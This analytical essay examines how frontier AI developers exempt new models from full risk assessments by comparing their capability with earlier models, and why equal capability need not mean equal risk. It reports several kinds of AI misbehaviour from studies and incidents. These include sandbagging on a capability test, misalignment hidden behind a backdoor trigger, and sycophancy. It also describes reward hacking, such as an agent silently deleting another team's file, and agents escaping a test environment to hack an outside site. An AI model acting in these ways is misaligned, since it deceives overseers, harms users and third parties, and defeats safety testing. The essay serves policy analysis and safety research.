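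Meta also chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, including models from other companies, to anticipate a new model's risks and the assessments it will need. Of these provisions, this is the closest to a capability-delta exemption that uses a rival's model as the reference. But Meta evaluates the reference models itself and includes the results in its published reports, so outsiders can check the comparison.

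### Anthropic's marginal risk analysis

According to GovAI, each major version of Anthropic's policy has given the company more room to loosen its restrictions because of what rivals do. In 2023 it could do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2 on, it could do so if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In version 3 Anthropic turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

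Version 3.4 defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly by such an analysis, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

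If the analysis plays a "major role" in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and then inform the Board and the Trust. The policy does not define "major role". The officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means, so would probably decide whether this rule applies, even though it limits the officer's own authority.

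Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total. This helps guard against the argument's main weakness, because readers learn the size of the whole risk as well as Anthropic's share. And Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

Rivals' positions can also make a developer's commitments stricter. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. It will also match or exceed its competitors' precautions if all competitors at that capability level can make such an argument, so this commitment does not apply if even one of them cannot.

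### Three companies and no one responsible

Suppose existing models and tools create a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. Companies A, B and C each release two models a year. Each model is slightly more capable than the last one on the market, whoever made it, and adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. All three companies have a rule that an increase this small is acceptable.

The risk rises by 0.6 points a year and reaches 4% after five years. Every one of the 30 releases has followed the rule, and every company has correctly reported that its latest model added almost nothing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk grows across the industry without anyone detecting it. (The same drift can occur within one developer's models.)

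Asking what each company adds in total would not help much. If A withdrew all its models, attackers would switch to B's and C's, which are nearly as good, and the risk would stay close to 4%. The same is true of B and C, so each company can honestly say that the world would be hardly any safer without it. But if all three withdrew, the risk would fall back to 1%, so together they have added three percentage points, far more than the sum of their separate contributions.

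The same problem arises when two models are equally capable. If developer B's model only matches developer A's, it adds little as long as A's is available. But A can then make the same argument about B's model to justify keeping its own on the market.

### The case that one company's restraint changes little

Defenders of the argument can accept all this and reply that C controls only its own models. If C stops, the risk hardly changes, and C gives up revenue and influence. Anthropic says in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Google likewise says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

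GovAI agrees that the collective action problem is real, but argues that restraint might matter more than the example suggests. A pause would credibly signal that a company takes the risk seriously, and could prompt governments or other companies to act. GovAI also argues that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation than it has.

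The case for continuing is also weaker for some decisions than for others. A company with the most capable model can't say that an equally capable one is already available. The argument also doesn't excuse a company from adopting cheap safeguards, even if its rivals don't. It is most persuasive when a safeguard is very expensive and a rival model with weak safeguards is already on the market.

GovAI warns that if a developer promises to pause but is allowed to continue when its marginal risk is small, it has an incentive to argue that this risk is small even when it isn't. GovAI therefore prefers that a company openly drop a promise it won't keep.

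### Moving and frozen baselines

The EU's AI Act also compares models with those of other companies, but it uses the comparison to impose duties. Its rules on systemic risk apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A new model that only matches its most advanced rivals is therefore subject to these rules.

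Because the standard moves with the frontier, a model can also drop below it without becoming any safer. A model that matched the best of 2024 may be far behind the best of 2026 and still have all its original capabilities. The Act partly offsets this by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and this presumption doesn't lapse when better models appear. But the Commission can change this compute threshold, and a provider can argue that its model is an exception.

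Developers often define their capability thresholds against a fixed baseline instead. They compare every new model with the tools available on a set date, or with a world without AI, regardless of what rivals have released since.

| Developer | Threshold | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | Speeding up its own AI research (High level) | Its researchers' work in 2024 |
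| Anthropic | Replacing scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google | Misuse | No generative AI |
| Meta | Making major cyberattacks cheaper or faster | No frontier AI |

OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, while Anthropic's includes the chatbots available in 2023. Anthropic's date is less firm, because it appears only as an example in a footnote. OpenAI kept the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons in its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework.

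In the example of the three companies, suppose a model needs stronger safeguards once risk is one point above its starting level. The tenth release, after about 20 months, would reach that limit, and so would every later one, whichever company made it. If the baseline moved after each release, no model would ever reach the limit.

A frozen baseline becomes harder to test against as it ages. Testers can keep a control group from using AI, but they can't restore the internet of 2021 or erase what the group's members have since learned from chatbots. The baseline also becomes less informative once most models on the market exceed the threshold, because the comparison no longer shows which of them most needs attention. A company may still need to look at rivals' models to see where its safeguards would help most.

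A developer that freezes its baseline can still use the marginal risk argument at a later stage. OpenAI and Google both use a frozen baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, then take rivals' models into account when they decide how strong those safeguards must be. For example, a rival's release can reduce the safeguards OpenAI must apply to a model it has rated High in biology, though it can't change the rating.

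## Measuring how much more capable one model is than another

Whichever model serves as the reference, the developer has to measure how much more capable the new one is. The main candidate measures are effective compute, pretraining loss, indices that combine many benchmarks, and the length of task a model can complete. For some pairs of models, the new model would be exempt under one of these measures but need a full assessment under another.

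### How to calculate effective compute

A developer starts with a family of baseline models, trained by the same method with different amounts of compute. It gives them all the same test and fits a curve to their scores against training compute. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a baseline model would need to match the new model's score. It does the same for the reference model, and divides the new model's figure by the reference model's to get the multiple, K.

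Suppose baseline models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute score 40, 50 and 60 points. Each tenfold increase adds 10 points, so the curve is

score = 40 + 10 × log10(compute)

The reference model scores 60, which corresponds to 100 units. The new model scores 65, which corresponds to about 316 (10^2.5) units. K is therefore about 3.2, and a rule with a fourfold margin exempts the new model. The developer may have used only 120 units to train it, with better methods accounting for the rest.

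On this test, a fourfold increase in compute adds about 6 points. If the 5-point gain could be off by 1.5 points either way, K could be from 2.2 to 4.5, so the developer can't tell whether the model is exempt. A flatter curve widens the range. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points, the same gain would give a K of 10, with a range from 5 to 20.

The new model in this example also scores above every baseline model, so the developer has to extend the curve past its data. This will often happen at the frontier, because few companies would train an old design at record scale just to calibrate a test.

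### Why Anthropic counted post-training in months

Post-training is hard to place on such a curve because it can raise a model's score a lot with little compute. Anthropic had no metric for these gains, so it relied on its six-month limit.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) expresses improvements in capability as a "compute-equivalent gain", the increase in training compute that would have improved the benchmark score by the same amount. It applies this measure to techniques that developers use after initial training, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

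By these estimates, one cheap technique could exceed Anthropic's fourfold margin by itself. But each estimate applies to one technique on one kind of task. Two techniques worth fivefold each may be worth much less than 25-fold together if they correct the same mistakes. Such estimates would have been hard to turn into a single number for a new model.

Counting months avoids this problem, but it relies on post-training improving at a fairly steady rate. Anthropic's later figures for its Sonnet models suggest otherwise. On the company's capability index, the model known as Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained 2.9 points over 3.5 Sonnet in about four months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained another 7.6 points in the next four.

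### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. The model reads a text it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04. A lower loss means better predictions.

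Du (2024) supports treating loss as a measure of capability. Models with the same loss did equally well on various tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data, provided they shared a training corpus, tokenizer and architecture. On certain tasks, however, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a specific threshold. This is a problem for any exemption with a margin above 1, because a small improvement in loss could take a model past that threshold.

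On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the industry use loss as a common measure. He argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He suggested that developers could each adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

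Pachocki also published OpenAI's own losses. According to Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct token rises from 37% to 47%.

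Loss has several advantages as a screening test. It is a single number, it doesn't top out as quickly as most benchmarks, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also requires no clever prompting, so testers are less likely to underestimate a model's capabilities by eliciting them poorly.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Losses are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

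The first difficulty arises partly because the result depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 120 for each. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the first model has a loss of 1.2 per token and the second 0.8. The same problem can arise between models from one company. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

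### Kaplan's reply: equal loss, unequal models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's losses in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers and completed tasks. It can also be compared only between models from the same company. The table lists loss alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article.

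| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Models with the same loss are at the same point on any curve of loss against compute, so a screening test based on loss would have given K = 1 for all three Sonnets and exempted the two later ones. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than twice the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

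The error is worse for the OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Kaplan points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. An exemption based on loss would have failed in the same way, because OpenAI could have assessed GPT-4.5 in full and then treated o3 as a weaker model that needed no assessment. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's loss on OpenAI's graph is barely lower than that of GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier.

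A developer can't correct for this by adding a fixed allowance for reinforcement learning, because the relation between loss and the index keeps changing. The index rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 while loss fell by 0.002, and it rose by 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 while loss fell by 0.011. Models from the same company can also rank differently on the two measures. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a lower index score (175.8 against 177.4).

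OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast, according to Cotra and Denain. Progress on the capability index did not speed up as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. The hypothesis appeared in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the acceleration in loss could be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out data is small.

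### Kaplan's other two objections and his alternative

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. A developer that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse model or misreport its results, which auditors could more easily detect.

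In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would spot this trick, but other cases are less clear. A company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could affect the loss. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

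The same incentive exists under a capability-delta exemption. A developer that wants to avoid a full assessment benefits if its new model looks only slightly better than the last.

Finally, Kaplan argues that a limit on loss could make models less safe, because developers would train smaller base models and then apply much more reinforcement learning. A badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat, and Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, so it has many chances to design one badly.

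In support, Kaplan published misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores are better, and the scores fell as the models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan also concedes that models with a lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor, although the monitoring models also improve.

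Kaplan's alternative, as 机器之心 describes it, is to keep loss as an early warning and add several other measures:

- a combined capability index, measured after post-training
- internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- the degree to which AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee

Outside evaluators working inside each company would test its strongest unreleased models. Kaplan also supports a pause of some days between finishing a new frontier model and using it for AI research, so testers have time to assess it.

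Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss as one part of a wider system. They agree that it would be incomplete, and think that post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. Kaplan's and Pachocki's views are closer than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki had also proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

Kaplan's article also weakens the case for using raw compute to measure capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California's SB 53. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in a single training run. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers.

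### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic adapted, is based on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. For each model and benchmark, it assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. A model doesn't have to take every benchmark, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes, because the formula puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. This also lets a company mix its private tests with public ones.

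Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 73% and one at 170 scores 88%. Near the top, the benchmark saturates and stops distinguishing between models. A model at 190 scores 98% and one at 200 scores 99%, so a couple of faulty questions could hide the 10-point difference in capability. An index can avoid saturation only if somebody keeps adding harder benchmarks.

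The error ranges are wide compared with the differences that matter for an exemption. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is 6.9 points wide, the same as the gap on Anthropic's index between Fable 5.2 and the company's strongest internal model in November 2026. The error in a difference can be smaller if both models take the same tests, because some errors cancel out. But an index with errors this large could not establish a lead as small as the 1.5 points Anthropic reported for its unreleased Model 2.

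The measured gap between two models also depends on testing conditions. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 3 points, 179.4 to 176.4. However, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in the configurations available to the public.

An index point also has no fixed meaning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that calling a new model a "small increment" requires a scale on which one unit is always the same amount of improvement, as one degree is on a thermometer. In his view, no existing measure of AI capability has this property. A margin of five index points might therefore allow a trivial improvement at one level and an important one at another. Effective compute has a clearer unit but the same problem, since quadrupling it may improve ability greatly at one stage and hardly at all at the next.

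### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in hours of human work. It has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, much like the one above, using the time people need as the measure of difficulty. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

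A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index, and a rule could state its margin as a multiple, such as a doubling, but the estimates are very imprecise. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, so even a fourfold difference between two such models could be hard to establish.

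The upper limit was so high because METR had too few long tasks to show where the model began to fail. METR has since built harder tasks, on which public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, according to its November 2026 capability update. Each extension takes a lot of work, because someone has to do the tasks or at least estimate how long they would take. Since most of the tasks involve software, a model could become much better at biology without any change in its horizon.

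The index and the time horizon can also give different rates of improvement. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time horizon showed a 40% acceleration that October.

### How an average can hide a dangerous jump

Suppose a screening test averages scores across ten subjects. A new model matches the reference model in nine of them but scores 60 in virology, where the reference model scored 30. Its average is only 3 points higher. On the curve used earlier, where 10 points correspond to a tenfold increase in compute, K is 10^0.3, or about 2, and the model is exempt. On a curve for virology alone with the same slope, K would be 1,000.

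A capability index has the same weakness because it gives each model a single value of C. If a model scores higher than expected on one benchmark out of dozens, the fit treats most of the difference as noise.

An average score across subjects has less noise than a score in one subject, which makes it attractive for a cheap screen, but averaging also removes most of the signal from a jump in one subject. Comparing the models separately in each dangerous subject, as the EU Code does, keeps that signal but produces more false alarms. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of exceeding the margin by luck, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A developer that wants few false alarms must use longer tests or wider margins. It would be reasonable to accept more false alarms in virology than in, say, general coding, because missing a real jump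 in virology could do far more harm.

### When the screening test is wrong

If the screening test understates a new model's capabilities, the developer skips the assessment that could have revealed the mistake. An uplift trial, for example, can show that a model helps people in ways its benchmark scores did not suggest.

Poor elicitation is the most common reason a comparison understates the new model's gain. If testers underestimate both models equally, the comparison may still be roughly right. But the reference model has had a full assessment, in which specialists spent weeks finding the best prompts and tools for it, while the new model may get only a quick automated run. Suppose the reference model scored 60 after that work, and the new model scores 62 in the quick run but could reach 75 with the same effort. The developer would measure a gain of 2 points when the real gain is 15.

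Limits on the length of answers can have a similar effect. If models differ in how well they use extra text, as the METR researchers suggest, two models may tie on a test that allows only short answers but differ greatly on one that allows long answers. A screening test is likely to use the shorter limit to save money, but an attacker willing to pay for more computing time could allow longer answers.

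A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave models an arithmetic test. The models could read documentation stating that if they scored above 50%, their arithmetic skills would be removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when the documentation gave it a reason to do well. The researchers designed the test to bring out sandbagging, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in practice. But a screening test creates a similar situation, since a score above a set level has consequences for the model, and the model's training data may include descriptions of such rules.

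If a model sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) in one subject, it would be hard to see in an average score. Pretraining loss is probably harder for a model to manipulate, because developers can measure it before the later training that might give the model a reason to underperform. A developer could therefore use loss alongside a capability index and run a full assessment if the improvement on either exceeded its margin. This would catch some models whose capabilities the index understated, but not those whose gains came entirely from reinforcement learning.

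A developer also has trouble learning how often its screening test fails, because only the models it flags get the full assessment that would show whether the test was right. After screening 20 models and flagging five, a developer might know that three of the flags were correct but not know how many of the other 15 models it should have assessed.

To find out, it would have to assess some of the models that passed, preferably chosen at random. OpenAI's periodic deep dives could serve this purpose.

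## Why equal capability does not mean equal risk

Suppose a developer could measure capability perfectly and found that its new model was exactly as capable as one it had fully assessed. The new model could still be more dangerous. Capability is what a model can do when a skilled user gets the best out of it. The harm it causes also depends on four other things:

- behaviour, or what the model tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it
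- safeguards, such as training to refuse, filters and account checks
- access, meaning who can use the model and which tools, data and freedom to act it has
- scale, or how many people use it and how often

A developer can change any of these without making the model more capable. The EU Code covers some of them by requiring providers to consider known differences in safeguards and use, but a rule that compares only capability misses all four.

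### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

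The update was routine. OpenAI regularly adjusts the post-training of its ChatGPT models by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This time the changes concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data. One rewarded the model during reinforcement learning for the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

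Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests that mostly covered harm a malicious user might do. Staff also talked to the model, and a small trial compared users' reactions to the new and old versions. The automated results generally looked good and the users liked the model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It decided to rely on the automated results and the user trial, which it later called the wrong decision.

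By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. One lesson it listed was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and flawed personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them exactly. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

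Comparing capabilities could not have caught this fault, because the update changed how the model treated people, not what it could do. A full assessment might have missed it too, because it tests for catastrophic risks, and this fault put ordinary users asking for advice at risk. The episode is a much better reason to test behaviour before every update than to repeat every weapons test.

### Emergent misalignment

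Training on one narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance arguing that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

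The researchers also trained a model on the same faulty code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the apparent deceit in the original examples seems to have mattered more than the code. In another version, the examples contained faulty code only when the user's message included a certain trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers almost only when the trigger was present, so testers who didn't know the trigger would have seen little wrong.

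Training a model to write faulty code is unlikely to raise its scores on a capability test. A developer that compared the fine-tuned model with the original would find no gain and exempt it. OpenAI's footnote on models derived from one below the High capability threshold seems to allow this exemption.

Betley and colleagues chose bad data on purpose, and the effect was weaker in most of the other models they tried, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary updates often go wrong in this way. But a developer can also accidentally teach a model bad habits by rewarding it for passing a flawed test. Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

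This kind of misalignment is also uneven, so a short test can easily miss it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a narrowly fine-tuned model's behavior varied from question to question. They could partly predict the variation from the model's internal activity as it read each question before fine-tuning. If this works more widely, developers could use it to choose which questions to ask an updated model.

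### Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating to make a task count as done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while the company's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

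The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one of Faisal's examples, someone asked an agent to free up space in a storage area several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

These two results are weaker evidence about behaviour because the models are not equally capable. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines many tests of AI models into an Intelligence Index. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on this index, 12 points more than 3.8 Flash (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The company rebuilt the index in October, and Argon scored 50 on the new version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Neon then scored 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The two versions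 have different scales, so the gaps can't be added, but Neon is clearly well ahead of 3.8 Flash.

The comparison shows that a weaker model can behave much worse than a stronger one. A rule that exempts every model weaker than an assessed one gives no protection against this. The comparison doesn't show that equally capable models behave differently, and some of the gap may come from capability, since an agent that can't finish a task honestly has more occasion to cheat.

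GPT-6.2 Astra is a closer match for Neon. The two came out a day apart and ranked second and third on the index, but Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked first, cheated in 4.1%, so cheating didn't rise or fall steadily with capability among the top three. The gap between Astra and Neon is less certain than it looks, however, because each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others would also score 8.0%.

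The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a compatible conclusion from its own cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's finding that cheating was substantially shaped by training techniques, "not just raw capability". AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the test or did something the rules prohibited, and it never told a model to cheat. It used an AI monitor to find the cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

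Gemini 3.8 Flash had itself received a capability-delta exemption. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), reports that the company assessed Gemini 3.7 Flash in full and found that it reached none of the thresholds. The company then judged that 3.8 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities and no material gains in the areas its safety framework covers, and concluded that it was unlikely to reach a threshold either.

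That inference may well be right, because cheating on office tasks is weak evidence of whether a model can help make a weapon. Google DeepMind also ran automated content-safety tests and had specialists question the model. But the card lists no test for cheating. If 3.7 Flash cheated as often, the company's comparison could be accurate and the problem could still carry over to the next model.

### Safeguards

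Two models of similar capability can differ in how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time with Neon and 1.4% with Astra. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give an attacker about a 44% chance of success with Neon and 13% with Astra. For biological weapons, the rates per attempt were 6.2% and 2.9%. A successful attempt doesn't necessarily teach the attacker anything that would make a weapon work, because that depends on the model's capability.

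Safeguards can also differ for the same model, as they did when Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations.

Google loosened the safeguards on cybersecurity work in one variant, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, so that defenders can use it to look for flaws in software. According to i-SCOOP's *Gemini 3.8 Flash brings near-frontier reasoning to a workhorse model*, Google compensates by restricting the variant to approved users, with priority for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and people who maintain software. If Google opened it to everyone, its risk would rise even though its test scores stayed the same.

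### Access

An agent that cheats in a sealed test spoils a score, but one with internet access can damage other people's property. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. That escape took skill, so capability was part of the cause. The incidents at Anthropic, by contrast, began with models having internet access that the company had not intended to give them.

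Access to other agents' work can also change how a model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, most cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of earlier submissions, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

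The models were the same in each comparison, so their capability can't explain the difference. A developer that tests one agent at a time could find almost no cheating and then sell the model for use in teams, where cheating is common.

Releasing a model's weights is the largest change in access. Anyone can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded, which rules out the remedy OpenAI used in April 2025. This matters for models' behaviour as well as for misuse. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test.

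### Scale of use

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a model gives dangerous advice to one user in a million each week, it would affect 500 people a week at that scale, but on average one person every 20 weeks in a product with 50,000 users. A test on 10,000 simulated users would have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem.

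The way people use a model can also change. In spring 2025, OpenAI said that people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than it had seen a year earlier. An assessment from 2024 could have been sound when OpenAI made it and out of date by then, even if the model had not changed.

Exemptions tend to go to small, cheap models, which are often the most widely used. Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users. The weaker 3.8 Flash runs in the Gemini app and in Google's AI search, and Google recommends it for running large numbers of agents cheaply. A capability comparison would correctly show that 3.8 Flash is less capable, but not that far more people are exposed to its faults.

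### What a capability ceiling does limit

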